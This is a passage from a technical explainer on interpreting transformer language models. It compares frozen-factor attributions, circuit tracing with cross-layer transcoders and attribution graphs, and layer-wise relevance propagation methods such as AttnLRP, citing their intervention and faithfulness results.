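The best reply is that nobody proposes to explain a model with $M$, which makes no use of the model's weights. Golden's matrices are products of those weights and of factors that the model computed while producing its answer. The weights stay the same for every text, so explanations of different texts share most of their parts, and anyone can follow the calculation from layer to layer.

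For attention, the choice of what to freeze is also less arbitrary than for a plain product. The attention weights determine which tokens a head reads, and the value matrix determines what it passes on. It is reasonable to hold the attention weights fixed while studying the value matrix, as long as the weights are eventually studied too. A particular choice is harder to defend for SwiGLU, where both factors are functions of the same token and neither is obviously the "content".

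Structure narrows the possible explanations but doesn't prove that the remaining one is right. Baroni and colleagues found that freezing just the final normalisation scale of GPT-2 Small gives estimates of each attention head's direct effect that are off by 49% on average. A stronger test is to change something inside the model and check whether the explanation predicted the result.

### Circuit tracing

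*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) combined freezing with tests of this kind on a small 18-layer language model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. Its method replaces the feed-forward layers with a separately trained network, called a cross-layer transcoder, instead of freezing the gates in those layers.

The transcoder consists of millions of units called features. Each feature reads the model's running vector at one layer and helps reconstruct the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises activating many features at once, which tends to give each feature a recognisable meaning, such as "the word 'digital'" or "say a sport". The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active for an average token.

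A model that uses the transcoder in place of its feed-forward layers is only a rough copy. For the 18-layer model, the copy chose the same next token as the original in about half of the test cases (which left out tokens that the original had found easy to predict). To explain a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore make three adjustments:

1. They hold the attention weights at the values from the original model.
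2. They do the same with the normalisation scales.
3. At each layer and token, they add an error term equal to the difference between the true feed-forward output and the transcoder's reconstruction.

The result, which they call the local replacement model, gives exactly the original output on that prompt. The signals between its features are linear. If feature $s$ has activation $a_s$ and reaches feature $t$ with total weight $w_{s \to t}$, then the input to feature $t$ is

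$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\,w_{s \to t} ,$$

where the sum also includes the token embeddings and error terms. Plotting these contributions as arrows gives an attribution graph, which shows how information flows from the prompt to the prediction.

The only nonlinearity left is each feature's activation function, which leaves inputs above a threshold unchanged and sets lower ones to zero. This makes the local replacement model piecewise affine, though its output can jump where a feature switches on. What holds within one of its regions is not guaranteed to hold for the original model, because the original's attention weights and normalisation scales change with the prompt.

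### What the error terms hide

The exact match is guaranteed here too. If the transcoder reconstructed every output as zero, the error terms would contain the entire computation and the match would still be exact. Ameisen and colleagues state that the match does not show that the two models use the same mechanisms.

A graph explains less when more of the computation passes through error terms, which have no inputs in the graph and no interpretation. The reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the largest transcoder of the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku's. In one example graph, 61% of the influence on the output traced back through features to the prompt, and the rest started at error terms. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the share traced to the prompt was 37%. When a user asked Haiku for malware in scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error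 term, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal.

### Testing the graphs by intervention

In one test, Haiku added 36 and 59. The graph showed one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for a first number ending in 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98. The last digit was wrong but the tens digit survived, as two separate pathways would predict. (They caution against reading too much into the 8, since suppressing the 9 instead gave 91.)

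Across many pairs of features, the influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching off the earlier feature. A correlation of 1 would mean that the graph put all the effects in the right order. This result is much stronger evidence than an exact match, because a wrong graph could have failed the test.

A harder test applied the same disturbance to the local replacement model and to the original model. One layer later, the two responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the squared error was about 40% of the size of the effect. The differences grew considerably over further layers, particularly in magnitude. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the cause is the frozen normalisation scales, which can't shrink a disturbance as the real ones would. The graphs are therefore better at showing which feature affects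 which than at predicting how much the output will change after many layers.

The researchers kept the attention weights fixed during their feature interventions, as in the method they were testing. A feature that matters mainly because it redirects attention would therefore look unimportant in both the graph and the experiment.

### Why does the model attend there?

Sometimes the model's answer depends entirely on which token attention selects. Ameisen and colleagues give the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". Attention heads that complete repeated patterns attend to a token that previously followed "Aunt" and copy it. With frozen attention, the graph shows that "Sally" in the prompt led to "Sally" in the output, but not how the heads found it.

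A multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended gives an even less useful graph. The correct answer, 1945, is option B, and the graph traces the model's answer mainly to a feature for text that follows "(b)", which is active on the correct option. It doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues found that freezing attention made their graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts.

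They propose attributing the attention scores themselves. A score is a product of a query and a key, so if the vectors for tokens $i$ and $j$ are sums of features, $x_i = \sum_s a_s d_s$ and $x_j = \sum_t b_t d_t$, then the score is

$$x_i^{\mathsf T} W_Q^{\mathsf T} W_K\, x_j = \sum_{s,t} a_s b_t \; d_s^{\mathsf T} W_Q^{\mathsf T} W_K\, d_t .$$

Each term corresponds to a pair of features, one at the attending token and one at the token it attends to. For the multiple-choice question, a large term might pair "looking for the answer" with "correct answer". This expansion is exact before softmax and doesn't require freezing either factor. But with 100 active features at each token, one score in one head has 10,000 pairs, and several heads may act together, so that no head's score makes sense by itself. The expansion also covers only the scores. Softmax makes each attention weight depend on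 all of them, so a complete account must also explain why the other scores were lower.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which treats the attention scores differently, passes the model's output score backwards, dividing each unit's share, or relevance, among the unit's inputs. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes the guiding principle as conservation, meaning that the relevances in every layer should add up to the prediction's score. The paper also notes that early versions for transformers used these rules only in the attention blocks, not in the feed-forward ones.

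LRP is closely related to freezing. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes LRP as the input times a modified gradient, the same form as the detached Jacobian's contributions. An earlier method, from *XAI for Transformers*, freezes the softmax weights and normalisation scales and passes relevance only through the remaining parts.

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) keeps the normalisation scales frozen but no longer freezes attention. When two functions of the input are multiplied, each factor receives half of the relevance, like the average in the table for $x_1x_2$. The paper justifies this with the game-theoretic idea behind SHAP. If both factors start at zero and are restored one at a time, the second one restored raises the product from 0 to its full value and gets all the credit. Averaging over both orders gives each factor half.

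Half of an attention head's relevance therefore goes to its values and half to its attention weights. The second half continues through softmax to the queries and keys. Achtibat and colleagues approximate softmax by its tangent at the actual scores. They assign part of the relevance to the tangent's constant term, because softmax gives nonzero weights even when all its inputs are zero.

In the two-token head, which outputs 2.76, the contributions come out as follows.

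| Method | First token | Second token | Assigned to neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen attention weights | 2.64 | 0.12 | 0 |
| AttnLRP | 1.48 | 0.11 | 1.17 |

Adding the same number to every score leaves the attention weights unchanged, but it changes how AttnLRP's softmax rule divides relevance among the scores. So AttnLRP also depends on conventions that the model's output does not determine.

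### Do the relevances predict what matters?

Achtibat and colleagues tested their method by replacing parts of the input with a neutral value, once starting with the most relevant parts and once with the least relevant. If the ranking is good, the model's confidence falls quickly in the first case and slowly in the second. The faithfulness score is the area between the two curves, so higher is better.

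| Method | Image model (ViT-B-16) | Llama 2 7B, film reviews | Llama 2 7B, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Input times ordinary gradient | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Attention maps weighted by gradients | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| LRP with frozen softmax and normalisation | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| The same with a noise-reducing rule | 6.06 | not tested | not tested |
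| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

For the language model, AttnLRP scored about 40% higher than the version with frozen softmax. For the image model, most of the gain came from the noise-reducing rule, and unfreezing softmax added only 0.13. All the LRP methods did far better than the ordinary gradient, which is good evidence that frozen factors can give useful rankings even though their slopes are wrong.

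In a second test, Achtibat and colleagues had models answer questions about a passage and checked whether the most relevant token lay inside the correct answer. For Mixtral 8x7B, it did 96% of the time with AttnLRP and 50% with frozen softmax. For Flan-T5-XL, the figures were 94% and 91%. The researchers attribute Mixtral's larger gap to its additional nonlinear parts, which include gated feed-forward layers and a softmax used to choose among groups of them. The gap therefore doesn't measure the effect of freezing attention alone. The test also assumes that the model relied on the answer in the passage, which the researchers concede is not entirely accurate.

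Later work has extended the rules. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) also assigns relevance to a token's position. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies propagation rules to the graph of operations that automatic differentiation records, so the rules don't have to be rewritten for each architecture.

Relevances can rank the inputs correctly but still get the amounts wrong. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) compares relevances with the effect of removing one part of the input at a time. In the two-token head, removing the first token lowers the output from 2.76 to 1, a drop of 1.76. That token's relevance is 2.64 with frozen weights and 1.48 with AttnLRP. AttnLRP is closer in this case, but neither method gives the actual effect, even though both start from the exact output.
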